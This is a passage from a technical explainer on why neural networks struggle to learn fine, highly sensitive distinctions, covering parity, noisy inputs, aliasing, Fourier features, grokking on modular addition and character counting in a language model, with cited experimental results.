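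Paren also gave the networks several clues to the label at once. Five short parities each predicted it 60 per cent of the time, and one longer parity predicted it perfectly. When trained on 8,000 strings, both the plain networks and the transformers usually failed to use the longer parity if it had ten or more bits. When trained on new strings at every step, the plain networks improved, but the transformers often did worse, even after 100,000 steps. The transformers could no longer memorise the data, and in some cases they learned hardly anything.

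The comparison does not isolate the effect of network design. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters, and the two kinds of network also differed in learning rate, input format and the measures used to prevent overfitting. But size alone does not account for the transformers' difficulty. A plain network with about 2,000 parameters learned parities with up to 18 bits from new strings, while a transformer with about 40,000 parameters struggled with 8 bits.

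### Writing out the intermediate steps

A transformer can avoid the problem by computing parity in stages. Take the string 101101. To answer in one go, the network has to produce an output that depends on all six bits, and flipping any of them reverses it. Alternatively, it can write down a running result after each bit, with 0 for even and 1 for odd:

| Step | Next bit | Previous result | New result |
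|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last result is 0, so the number of ones is even. Each new result depends on only two tokens, the next bit and the previous result, so its sensitivity is 2 however long the string is.

Hahn and Rofin prove that this works for any rule that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can apply by reading one symbol at a time. If the transformer writes down the machine's state after every symbol, the sensitivity of each step stays below a constant that does not depend on the input's length. They trained a small transformer to compute parity in this way. Its sharpness stayed low for strings of around 300 bits and did not clearly increase with length.

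Writing out the steps makes each one easier to learn, but the model then has to carry out many of them accurately. The whole calculation is still as sensitive as parity, because a flipped bit or a mistake at any step changes every later result. If each step is right 99.9 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the final answer for 300 bits is right only about 77 per cent of the time.

This suggests that language models that reason at length before answering can still learn some highly sensitive rules. If a rule breaks down into small steps, the model can learn the steps and apply as many as the input requires. But it also has to learn which steps to take. In Hahn and Rofin's experiment, the training data supplied the correct running result at every step, whereas a model that receives feedback only on its final answer has to find a useful sequence of steps itself. A model that answers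 immediately doesn't write intermediate steps, so it can't benefit from them.

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) studied a task in which breaking the problem down helped, though apparently not by lowering sensitivity. The model receives a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading from a central node, as a shuffled list of connections. Given the node at the end of one arm, it must write out that arm from the centre outwards. The only real choice is the first node after the centre, and one version of that choice is at least as hard as parity. Models trained in the usual way did no better than guessing, even on graphs with only nine nodes.

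The usual training method was part of the problem, because it gave the model the correct previous node when it predicted each new one. After the first choice, the model only had to look up one connection at a time, which did not teach it to trace an arm back from its end. When Frydenlund hid some of the correct nodes during training, the model had to trace several connections at once, and it learned the task on small graphs. Frydenlund began partly from the conjecture that sensitivity to the end node caused the difficulty, but found little experimental support for it.

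### From strings of bits to language

These results do not imply that a transformer will struggle with instructions in which one word reverses the meaning. Suppose an instruction has 100 tokens, and whether to delete a file depends on two of them: one that gives the file's status and one that is either "not" or a neutral word. The average sensitivity is 2. For outputs of +1 and −1, S/n is 0.02, compared with 1 for parity over all 100 tokens, and this ratio falls as the instruction gets longer if the decision still depends on only two tokens. Hahn and Rofin's theory therefore does not predict a steep, isolated solution here.

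An instruction with a long chain of negations, such as "do not fail to refuse to prevent", would be a closer match to parity, but readers rarely have to track more than a few negations. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that practical language tasks usually have much lower sensitivity than parity, and that the sentiment of a review often depends on only a few of its words.

They also tested whether their findings held for two collections of film reviews, SST and IMDB. Both transformers and LSTMs learned functions of increasing sensitivity during training, as they had with strings of bits, so this pattern seems to extend to text. But the transformers did not consistently end up with less sensitive functions than the LSTMs, which makes the evidence that transformers have a special preference for such functions weaker for text.

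Changing a random word in a sentence usually produces a sentence nobody would write, so a model's sensitivity to such changes is weak evidence of how it handles ordinary text. It matters more how often training includes pairs of plausible sentences that differ by one word and need different responses.

Transformers also seem better suited to text than to the small tasks that researchers use to study them. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced a transformer's fixed non-linear functions with ones tuned to a specific task. On algorithmic tasks such as addition, the tuned versions learned faster, often two to three times as fast, and generalised better. Few of these gains carried over from one algorithmic task to another. The gains on ordinary text were small, but they carried over between collections of text. Teney and colleagues conclude that the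 biases of standard transformers suit natural language better than computer code, and suit algorithmic tasks poorly.

They did not test parity, but if the same is true of it, a transformer will have less trouble with fine distinctions in text than its failure on 40 random bits suggests. The results on bits are most relevant to language tasks that require a model to combine many tokens exactly, such as checking a long calculation or tracking repeated reversals, especially when it must answer without writing out steps.

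## When a fine component is never learned or is replaced by a smoother rule

A trained network can miss a fine distinction for four common reasons. Training may have stopped too early, the network may be unable to represent the distinction, the training data may not determine it, or noise in the inputs may make a smoother rule the better predictor. The network's output can look much the same in all four cases, but the remedies differ.

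| Why the distinction is missing | More training | More data | A different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stopped too early | Fixes it | Helps if the new examples depend on the distinction more often | Can learn it sooner |
| The network cannot represent it | No effect | No effect | Fixes it |
| The data do not determine it | No effect, or strengthens the simpler rule | Fixes it if the competing rules disagree on the new examples | Changes which rule the network picks, not always to the right one |
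| Noise favours a smoother rule | Usually no effect | Only cleaner data help | Helps if the two rules predict almost equally well |

### Training stopped too early

Suppose a wide ReLU network has to learn the sum of two waves on a circle. A wave of frequency 3 holds 99 per cent of the target's variance, and a wave of frequency 31, about a tenth as tall, holds the other 1 per cent. The frequency-31 wave takes about 107 times as long to learn, for the reasons given two sections ago. When the squared error in the frequency-3 wave has fallen to 0.1 per cent of its starting value, the total loss has fallen to about 1.04 per cent of its own. Nearly all the remaining loss comes from the frequency-31 wave, because the network still hasn't learned 97 per cent of that wave's height.

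Doubling the training time lowers the loss only to 0.88 per cent, so on a graph of the loss the network looks as if it has finished learning. But bringing the fast wave to within 5 per cent of its correct height would take about 93 times as long as the training so far.

A component's share of the loss does not show how much it matters to the people using the system. If one training instruction in a hundred contains "not", a model that ignores the word may get only 1 per cent of instructions wrong, but those can include every case in which the assistant deletes the wrong files. Developers can detect this problem by measuring the error separately on examples that depend on the distinction. If that error is still falling while the overall loss looks flat, more training will help. Adding more of these examples also helps.

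### The network cannot represent it

For example, a two-layer ReLU network without adjustable constants cannot learn odd frequencies of 3 or more on a circle. The ReLU of a number z equals half of z plus half of its absolute value. For each unit in this network, z is proportional to cos(θ − φ), where θ is the position on the circle and φ depends on the unit's weights. The z term is therefore a wave of frequency 1, and the absolute value term repeats every half-turn, so it contains only even frequencies. The network's output is a sum of these units, so it cannot contain any odd frequency above 1.

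With an adjustable constant b, z becomes cos(θ − φ) + b. Its absolute value no longer repeats every half-turn, so the odd frequencies appear. When Basri and colleagues trained networks without these constants on odd frequencies, using 1,001 points, the error hardly changed after 1,800 steps. More steps would not have produced the missing wave, because the network has zero capacity for it in Wang and Gu's sense.

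Rounding can have a similar effect even when a network can represent the target in principle. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Why Shallow Networks Struggle to Approximate and Learn High Frequencies*, studied two-layer ReLU networks whose hidden units stay fixed while the output weights are fitted. When the input is a single number, the eigenvalue of the kth mode falls roughly as 1/k⁴. A computer stores numbers with a relative rounding error ε, and standard software discards modes whose eigenvalues are less than nε times the largest, where n is the number of units. Producing k modes takes at least k units, so the software can keep the kth mode only if 1/k⁴ is at least kε, which limits k to about ε^(−1/5).

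The limit is about 24 modes in single precision (ε = 2⁻²³) and about 1,351 in double precision (ε = 2⁻⁵²). The limit for each direction falls quickly as inputs gain dimensions. With ten-dimensional inputs, it is about 2 in single precision and 5 in double precision. These figures are rough because they leave out constant factors.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on arctan(25x), a curve that rises steeply in the middle. They compared ReLU units with triangular "hat" functions like those Hong and colleagues used. The hat functions' eigenvalues are all of similar size. On an interval, the two sets can build exactly the same curves. The table gives the mean squared error.

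| | 100 units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, single precision | 0.000096 | 0.00014 |
| Hat functions, single precision | 0.0000017 | 0.00000000013 |
| ReLU, double precision | 0.0000017 | 0.00000000013 |

In single precision, ten times as many ReLU units gave no improvement. Switching the larger network to double precision reduced its error on the same target about a millionfold.

In another test, the researchers fitted sums of two equally tall waves on the interval from −1 to 1, discarding every mode whose strength was below a billionth of the largest. When the faster wave had 9 cycles per unit of x, the ReLU network fitted both waves almost perfectly. When it had 27, the error was 0.47. Missing one wave entirely would give an error of 0.5, so the network had evidently kept the slower wave and lost nearly all of the faster one.

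Different starting weights can raise the limit. With activation functions such as tanh, larger input weights make each unit's output change more quickly with its input, which improved the fit to sharp features as long as there were enough units to cover the interval. Zhang and colleagues analysed only two-layer networks, so these figures do not show what a large modern network can represent.

The same limit can be useful when the labels are noisy. When 1,000 labels each had a random error of up to 0.5, a fit using hat functions reproduced the noise and had a mean squared error of 0.059 relative to the true curve. A ReLU network trained with Adam could not easily fit the rapid fluctuations, so its error was about 0.004.

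### The data do not determine it

The slow wave cos(x) and the fast wave cos(9x) are equal at ten evenly spaced points around a circle, starting at x = 0. This is because cos(9x) equals cos(10x − x), and 10x is a whole number of turns at each of these points. Halfway between neighbouring points, the two waves have opposite values. At x = π/10, for example, the slow wave is at 0.95 and the fast wave is at −0.95.

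Waves that agree on the sampled points are called aliases. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020) states that with n evenly spaced points, a cosine of frequency j has aliases at n − j, n + j, 2n − j, 2n + j and so on. For ten points and a frequency of 1, the first four are 9, 11, 19 and 21. A network that outputs any alias has zero training loss, so gradient descent has no error left to correct.

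Which wave the network learns depends on its built-in biases. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) derives a formula for models that fit the data exactly with the smallest possible weights. Gradient descent finds this fit when the model's features are fixed and its weights start at zero. In the formula, each alias's share of the fitted curve is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the aliases' eigenvalues. For the wide ReLU network on the circle, this gives 98.5 per cent to frequency 1, 0.5 per cent to frequency 9 and 0.4 per cent to frequency 11.

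The network would output the same smooth curve if the correct rule were cos(9x), because its training data would be identical. Its mean squared error over the whole circle would then be about 0.98, which is worse than the 0.5 it would get by outputting zero everywhere.

Removing the preference for slow waves would not solve the problem. If a model gave equal weight to every frequency up to 50, frequency 1 would make up only a tenth of the fitted curve, and nine faster waves would make up the rest. The model would fail on slow targets as well as fast ones. When different functions fit the training data equally well, a model needs a preference that suits the target, and that preference cannot come from the data.

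Networks designed to learn high frequencies quickly can fit their training samples but be wrong between them. SIREN, a network that uses sine waves in place of the ReLU, can learn fine detail in images and sounds. *A Structured Dictionary Perspective on Implicit Neural Representations* (2021) describes a SIREN with a high base frequency trained on 128 evenly spaced samples of a wave of frequency 23. Its training loss is zero, but waves of frequency 105 and 151 fit the same samples, and the network can mix them into its output. *Learnable Spectral Activations* (2026) trained networks on a grid of about 16,000 samples and tested them at the midpoints between samples. SIREN was much less accurate at the midpoints than on the grid, and giving it very high-frequency inputs produced severe errors there. The paper's own design stayed stable at the midpoints.

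Aliases also explain how a network without adjustable constants could match all 51 points from a wave of frequency 3. If the points are evenly spaced, a wave of frequency 48 (51 − 3) also passes through all of them, and the network can produce that wave because 48 is even.

More data can show which rule is correct if the competing rules predict different values for it. A single point halfway between two of the ten would show whether the target was cos(x) or cos(9x), if those were the only possibilities. It takes at least 19 evenly spaced points to rule out every combination of slower waves as an alternative to cos(9x).

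A preference for low frequencies does not always produce the curve a person would draw. Basri and colleagues trained a deep network on points with a stretch of data missing. The network filled the gap with a low-frequency swing instead of a more direct curve, because the direct curve needed some high frequencies at its ends.

The same problem arises with photographs. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on collages, each made of a handwritten digit and a photograph from CIFAR-10. Either half was enough to predict the label in training, but only one half was informative in each test. An ordinary ReLU network relied on the digit, which is simpler to classify, and did no better than chance (10 per cent) when only the photograph was informative.

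They then replaced the ReLU with an activation function tuned to favour the photographs, using extra collages in which only the photograph predicted the label. The network used the photographs much more, but with enough training even this network came to rely mainly on the digits. The researchers could shift what the network relied on because they had the extra data and knew which half of each collage they wanted it to use.

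### Noise makes a smoother rule the better predictor

A network can miss a fine distinction even with plenty of data and enough capacity and training time. *Trapped by simplicity*, by Peters, Deng and colleagues, studies networks trained on inputs that contain errors but have correct labels. The researchers draw a random string of bits, calculate its label and then flip each bit with probability p. The network trains on the altered strings with their original labels, and the researchers then test whether it has learned the rule for unaltered strings.

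The flips work like the miscounted votes in the election example of noise stability. Flipping a bit with probability p has the same effect as replacing it with a coin toss with probability 2p, so ρ is 1 − 2p. When the network predicts the label from the altered string, a component of degree j therefore keeps only (1 − 2p)ʲ of its strength:

| Noise rate | Degree 1 | Degree 5 | Degree 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
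| 5% | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 10% | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 20% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

The best prediction for an altered string is the sign of the shrunken sum. If the high-degree components shrink enough, the sign changes for some strings, so the best predictor is a different rule from the target.

One example is the three-bit AND rule, which gives 1 only if all three bits are 1. If a network receives 111 and each bit had a probability p of being flipped, all three bits are correct with probability (1 − p)³. This is 73 per cent when p is 0.1, so the best prediction is 1. When p is above about 0.21, the probability is less than half. The string probably contained a 0 before the flips, so a network that minimises its errors should output 0 for every string, regardless of the input.

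Parity behaves differently, although noise weakens it more than any other rule. It has only one component, so shrinking that component makes predictions less certain but never changes their sign. For the parity of four bits with 10 per cent noise, only the parity rule achieves the best possible accuracy of 70 per cent. Majority votes among an odd number of bits also remain the best predictor at any noise rate below one half. Noise therefore causes a highly sensitive rule to be replaced only if a smoother rule predicts the noisy data better.

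If the target rule depends on k bits and noise leaves all k unaltered more than half the time, the target is always the best predictor, because the observed string usually has the correct label. This covers any rule that depends on up to six bits at a noise rate of 10 per cent, and up to 68 bits at 1 per cent. Peters and colleagues found a similar threshold for their random rules, with the target usually still the best predictor below about 10 per cent noise.

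Noise weakens the fine components in the data but does not destroy them. Someone who knew the noise rate p could estimate a component of degree j from the noisy data and divide the estimate by (1 − 2p)ʲ. For a component of degree 10 with 10 per cent noise, this would require about 87 times as many examples to match the precision obtained from clean data. Ordinary training does not make this correction because it minimises the error of predictions made from the noisy inputs.

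### Which rules transformers recover

Peters and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs 300 times each per rule and noise rate, varying the starting weights and settings. When the rule was a majority vote among three or five bits hidden in a string of 20 to 50, they used 2,000 noisy training strings. The median transformer came close to the best possible accuracy. Even at modest noise rates, the best of the 300 LSTMs did worse than the median transformer.

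The parity of four bits among 20 was harder to learn, and many transformer and LSTM runs failed even on clean data. Some transformers still learned the rule from noisy data, while the LSTMs almost never did. Transformers' bias toward low-sensitivity functions may have helped by making them less likely to memorise individual strings.

These successes are special cases, because sparse parities and odd majorities are among the rules that remain the best predictor under noise. The researchers therefore tested 3,200 random rules, each depending on a few of ten bits, with noise rates of up to 30 per cent and 5,000 training strings. Transformers predicted the noisy labels almost as well as possible, with little sign of memorisation. But they usually failed on clean strings unless the target rule was nearly the same as the best predictor for noisy data.

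For random rules, the best predictor under noise tends to be less sensitive than the target. A random rule on n bits has an average sensitivity of about n/2. Peters and colleagues prove that for large n, the best predictor has a sensitivity of about

(n/π) · arccos(2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²))

which is 0.43n at 10 per cent noise, 0.34n at 20 per cent and 0.24n at 30 per cent. Several million random rules of five to eight bits produced no exceptions to the pattern. Exceptions do exist, though, including one weighted vote among six bits at a noise rate of 40 per cent.

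This experiment does not show that transformers' bias toward simple rules caused the failures. The smoother rule also predicted the training labels better, so a learner with no bias toward simplicity would have learned it too.

### The trap experiment

To separate the two explanations, Peters and colleagues chose a target that predicts noisy data almost as well as the smoother rule. It depends on eight bits hidden among 14 and outputs 1 if exactly three or four of the eight are ones. The noise rate was 20 per cent.

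At this noise rate, the best prediction is 1 when the network's input contains two, three or four ones. The two rules compared in the table differ only for strings with exactly two ones.

| | Three or four ones (the target) | Two, three or four ones |
|---|---|---|
| Best expected accuracy on noisy strings | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| Accuracy on clean strings | 100% | 89.1% |
| Average sensitivity | 3.5 | 2.6 |

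With 10,000 training strings, the transformers moved towards the smoother rule and failed to learn the target. The LSTMs also failed, but they memorised the training strings instead. The result supports the idea that a preference for low sensitivity leads transformers away from the target when the data barely favour either rule. However, the smoother rule still predicts slightly better, and that advantage alone may explain why the transformers moved towards it.

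The researchers then added a loss term that favours more sensitive functions by subtracting λ times an estimate of the function's average sensitivity. (The paper's abstract describes this as a penalty on high sensitivity, but the term in the experiment penalises low sensitivity.) With λ set to 1, transformers learned the target. The two rules had almost the same loss, so a small reward for sensitivity was enough to change which one had the lower total loss.

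The method worked only for a narrow range of λ. If λ is too small, the network still learns the smoother rule, and if it is too large, training favours functions more sensitive than the target. Someone using the method would also have to know in advance that the more sensitive rule was the right one.

The method did not work for a majority vote among four bits hidden in strings of 30, with 32 per cent noise. The transformers did not learn the target for many of the values of λ the researchers tried. The correct output is 1 when at least two of the four bits are ones, because ties count as 1. The best prediction from a noisy string, however, is 1 whenever any of the four is a one. On noisy data, this smoother rule is right about 2.2 percentage points more often than the target rule, whereas the gap was 0.4 points in the trap experiment.

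### When noise would hide a "not"

Peters and colleagues suggest that noisy text could make it harder for language models to learn exact skills such as arithmetic. They did not test this on text, and they note that the effect often requires more noise than natural data may contain. Their proofs and experiments also assume that all strings are equally common and that errors are independent. Strongly correlated errors can make the best predictor more sensitive instead of less.

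Some real instructions are rarer than others, so even a little noise can matter. Suppose an assistant learns from transcripts of spoken commands, and one command in a hundred contains "not". The transcription software wrongly adds or drops the word in 2 per cent of commands, but the labels show what the speaker wanted. Out of 10,000 commands, "not" appears correctly in 98 transcripts and wrongly in 198. The word is therefore wrong about two times in three when it appears, and the assistant makes fewer errors by ignoring it.

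With more transcripts from the same software, ignoring the word would still be the best policy. Better transcription would change that, because following the word leads to fewer mistakes than ignoring it once the software's error rate is below 1 per cent. Penalising a wrong deletion more heavily than other mistakes could also help, because the best policy depends on how heavily each error is penalised as well as how likely it is. The assistant could then ask for confirmation whenever it saw "not".

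### Tasks where the preference for simple functions hurts

The collage experiment was part of a search for tasks that suit ReLU networks poorly. Teney and colleagues optimised the activation function for each dataset, defining it by its height at about 50 points and adjusting those heights to improve accuracy on held-out examples. Each trial started with a newly initialised network. They measured a trained network's complexity by how much its output rose and fell along straight lines between training inputs.

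The search brought little improvement on image classification. Starting from the ReLU, it produced a function very similar to the GeLU, a smooth variant of the ReLU already in wide use. The preference for simple functions appears to suit these datasets.

The result changed when the networks had to output the class of the same images as a single number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven. ReLU networks became much less accurate, and the new activation functions helped considerably. More complex networks were also more accurate on this version of the task, but not on ordinary classification. The way developers encode the answer can therefore affect whether a preference for simple functions hurts, even if the images and the correct answers stay the same.

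The researchers also tested 16 spreadsheet-style datasets, where a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Ordinary networks generally did worse on these than decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds. New activation functions closed the gap, and the best results came from giving each column its own function, which let the network respond sharply to one column and smoothly to another. Some datasets still favoured simple functions over sharper ones.

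The gains were largest on algorithmic tasks. On addition modulo 27, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 27, the new activation function made learning about ten times as fast. Its shape resembled a sine wave, which suits a task whose answers repeat. ReLU networks also learned this task eventually, so the preference for simple functions only delayed learning. On some other algorithmic tasks, ReLU networks never did well on new examples.

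*A Scalable Walsh-Hadamard Regularizer to Overcome the Low-Degree Spectral Bias* reports a similar problem for networks whose inputs are zeros and ones. These networks tend to learn low-degree components first, which can make them less accurate on new examples from real-world data.

These comparisons show that a different model can help, but they do not always show why. A new activation function may help the network learn a sharp rule faster, or it may lead the network to a rule that works better on new examples when several rules fit the training data. For the spreadsheet datasets, accuracy on new examples does not distinguish between these explanations. Training the ReLU networks for longer and checking their training error would help show which one applies. If the error stayed high but kept falling, the networks would need more time. If it was already close to zero, they would have learned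 a different rule that fits the same data.

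## Fine distinctions that networks do learn

A target's frequency depends on how the inputs are represented, so a different representation can turn a rapidly varying target into a slowly varying one. Most cases in which networks learn fine distinctions involve such a change. The data may already come in a convenient form, or an engineer may re-encode them, but large networks mostly learn the new representation during training.

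### The same wave on a flower-shaped curve

Rahaman and colleagues tested this with points on a closed curve in the plane. A number z, from 0 to 1, gives the position along the curve. The point at z lies at an angle of 2πz, and its distance from the centre is

R(z) = 1 + ½ sin(2πLz)

The curve is a circle when L = 0 and a flower with 20 petals when L = 20. On the flower, the distance from the center varies between 0.5 and 1.5. The target is a wave in z, so it stays the same however many petals there are. The network receives only the two coordinates of each point, not z.

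In one experiment, the target was the sum of ten equally tall waves with frequencies from 20 to 200, sampled at 1,000 points. The bias towards slow waves weakened as the researchers added petals. In another experiment, the network classified each point by whether a single wave was above or below 0.5 there. For a given frequency, accuracy on the training points rose with the number of petals. With 20 petals, it was almost perfect at a frequency of 200.

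In the simplest case, a wave of frequency 20 on the 20-petal flower completes 20 cycles along the curve but always equals 2(R − 1), where R is the distance from the centre, so the network only has to measure that distance. This shortcut does not exist on a circle, where every point is equally far from the centre. The cosine wave of frequency 200 also depends only on distance. It completes 200 cycles along the curve but only five between the flower's inner and outer edges, though these are tightly packed near the edges.

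The frequency along the curve equals the frequency in the plane times the point's speed through the plane as z increases. On the 20-petal flower, the point moves up to ten times as fast as on the circle, so a function that varies slowly across the plane can vary quickly along the curve.

The training data determine the output only on the flower-shaped curve. Rahaman and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in their starting weights. Both classified nearly every point on the curve correctly, but their outputs differed over much of the plane around it.

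### Fourier features

Engineers can stretch the inputs deliberately. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, studied networks that output a pixel's colour from its two coordinates. Such networks normally produce blurred images. The researchers replaced the coordinates v with the values cos(2πb·v) and sin(2πb·v) for 256 different frequencies b.

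Two points on a line, at 0.50 and 0.51, have encodings with a similarity of cos(2π × 0.01) = 0.998 if the frequency b is 1. If b is 25, the similarity is cos(2π × 0.25) = 0, so the points look unrelated. With many frequencies, the similarity is the average of these terms. The neural tangent kernel of a very wide network depends only on this similarity, so adding high frequencies reduces how much training on one point changes the output at its neighbours, and the network learns fast waves sooner.

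The table gives accuracy on held-out data in decibels, where an increase of 10 decibels means the mean squared error is a tenth as large. For the two image tasks, the networks trained on a quarter of the pixels.

| Input encoding | Photographs | Images of text | MRI scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain coordinates | 19.3 | 18.4 | 26.1 |
| One sine and cosine per coordinate | 21.7 | 20.5 | 28.6 |
| Random frequencies | 25.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |

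Random frequencies reduced the error about fourfold for photographs and sixteenfold for images of text, which have sharper edges.

A network that uses the encoding still needs a preference among functions. When Tancik and colleagues fitted a curve through 32 points, giving more weight to high frequencies always made the training error fall faster, but beyond a certain level it increased the error between the points. They therefore had to tune the range of frequencies on separate examples. The range mattered much more than how the frequencies were distributed within it. Covering all frequencies is practical only for inputs with a few coordinates, because the number of waves required grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

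*On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (Xu, Zhang and Cai, 2025) reviews later methods that use related ideas to solve differential equations. Frequency scaling stretches the input. For example, if u = 10x, then sin(50x) becomes sin(5u), which is easier to learn. Frequency shifting moves a band of high frequencies down to low ones, which the network then learns, and hybrid methods combine networks with traditional solvers. The review still describes spectral bias as a serious obstacle in this field.

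Fourier encodings are still used. In *Dimension Expansion for Simulation-Efficient Nanophotonic Neural Networks*, Huang, Torfeh and colleagues (2026) trained a network to design tiny lenses from the coordinates of the point where the light should focus. Without their expanded encoding of those coordinates, the light at the focal point was about 60 per cent weaker. The expansion also multiplies the encoded coordinates together, so the Fourier encoding may not account for the whole difference.

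### Hidden layers as new inputs

Each hidden layer gives later layers a new representation of the data, which they must map to the correct labels. Xu and Zhou (2020), in *Deep frequency principle towards understanding why deeper learning is faster*, measured the frequency of this remaining mapping. They averaged the labels of images that lay close together in a hidden layer's representation and calculated how much of the variation in the labels remained.

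In one test, Xu and Zhou trained a network with five hidden layers of equal size on handwritten digits. Before training, the remaining target had a higher frequency at deeper layers, presumably because random weights scramble the images. This order reversed during training, and by the end the frequency fell steadily from the first hidden layer to the last. Xu and Zhou call this pattern the deep frequency principle.

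Xu and Zhou also compared four versions of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, with different numbers of convolutional blocks. In the deeper versions, the target left for the final layers moved to low frequencies sooner, and accuracy reached a given level in fewer epochs. They suggest that this is why deeper networks learn faster. However, a network that has learned to classify images will have grouped them by class in its final layers, whatever made it learn quickly, so the falling frequency may be partly a result of fast learning rather than its cause.

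### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is a clear case of a network learning its own representation. Modulo 113, the numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 = 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Each number was a separate token, so at the start 7 was no more similar to 8 than to 90, and the inputs had no smoothness for the network to use.

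In an example of grokking, the network soon fitted the training pairs but did badly on the others until, after about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It places each number a on a circle at an angle of 2πka/113, and does this for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Later layers combine the angles of a and b to get the angle of a + b. The network then scores each possible answer c by adding up five waves of the form

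cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

All five waves reach their peak of 1 only at the correct answer. One wave would not be enough, because with k = 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, barely less than the correct one. With all five waves at equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4. When the researchers removed the five frequencies from the network's output, its performance fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies instead slightly improved performance.

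The frequency k = 52 is high, near the maximum of 56, only if we list the numbers in their usual order, which the network never receives. If we relabel each number a as 52a modulo 113, addition works exactly as before, and the wave with k = 52 becomes the slowest possible wave.

Earlier researchers found that networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) explains that these researchers had arranged the numbers in the order that suits addition. Multiplication becomes addition if we write each number as a power of a fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. With the numbers arranged by exponent, the network uses only a few frequencies.

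Nanda and colleagues divide training on addition into three phases. The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 epochs. Over the next 8,000, it gradually shifted to the circular representation, although this did not show in the training or test loss. The memorised solution then faded, and accuracy on new pairs jumped. The training error was already tiny during the long delay before this jump, so the delay is different from the slow decay of high-frequency errors described earlier.

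Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, seems to have caused the change, because the circular solution fits the data with smaller weights. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks never learned the general rule. With enough training pairs, the delay disappeared.

Other networks solve modular addition somewhat differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that plain networks with one hidden layer use all the available frequencies, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that an image generator given pictures of the numbers instead of separate tokens also learned modular addition after a delay, again using periodic features.

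### Finding the bits that matter

In a sparse parity task, the label is the parity of k of the n input bits, and the network has to learn which k bits matter. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 kinds of small network on parities of two to four bits among 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable learning rate, every kind solved every version within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs.

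Fixed-kernel theory does not explain these results. A fixed kernel needs a very large number of features to fit all the possible parities reliably. There are 27,405 ways to choose four bits out of 30, while a network with ten hidden units has only about 320 parameters, so networks this small can succeed only by changing their kernel as they learn.

The accuracy usually stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. Barak and colleagues rule out the explanation that the network was guessing at random until it got lucky. If it had been, a few of their million runs would have succeeded very early, and none did. The time to success also depended mostly on the starting weights, and very little on which examples each batch contained.

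In a small case of their theory, the input is five bits, written as +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. A single ReLU unit starts with a weight of 1 on every bit, and training rewards it for agreeing with the label. The first step, averaged over all 32 strings, raises the weights on the two relevant bits by 3/16 of the learning rate and lowers the other three weights by 1/16 of it. One unit cannot compute this parity, but its weights already show which bits matter. Further steps increase the difference while the accuracy hardly changes.

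The difference is harder to detect in longer strings and for parities of more bits. In 100-bit strings, it is on the order of a tenth for a parity of two bits and a thousandth for a parity of four. The number of steps needed to learn a parity of k bits in a string of n bits therefore grows roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. Much of this growth is unavoidable, because any method that learns only from noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent does, provably needs at least about nᵏ steps.

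The hard part of learning sparse parity is finding the feature. Once a hidden unit responds only to the relevant bits, later layers no longer have to process the rest of the string. A distinction that depends on two words is therefore far easier to learn than one that depends on ten, even when both completely reverse the answer.

### Counting characters

Large language models also learn representations that distinguish similar inputs. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. In one example, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and "tin" makes 46, so the word fits. Adding a space and "aluminum" makes 51, one character over the limit, so the model has to start a new line.

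The model receives tokens, not characters, so to count characters it has to add up token lengths. It represents the running count as a position on a curve that ripples through about six dimensions. On a straight line, 150 counts would either be too close together to tell apart or require very large values. The ripples keep neighbouring counts apart, as the petals do for neighbouring points on the flower.

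Later parts of the model compare the count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left. Near its end, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that do not. The decision changes abruptly as a function of the text, but it is very simple in this representation. When the researchers replaced the part of the representation that holds the count with the pattern for a different count, the model's line-break decisions changed accordingly.

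Models often see fixed-width text in training, and predicting each line break depends on the number of characters in the line. Training would put much less pressure on a model to learn a similar representation for a distinction that rarely affects the next word.

### Adversarial images

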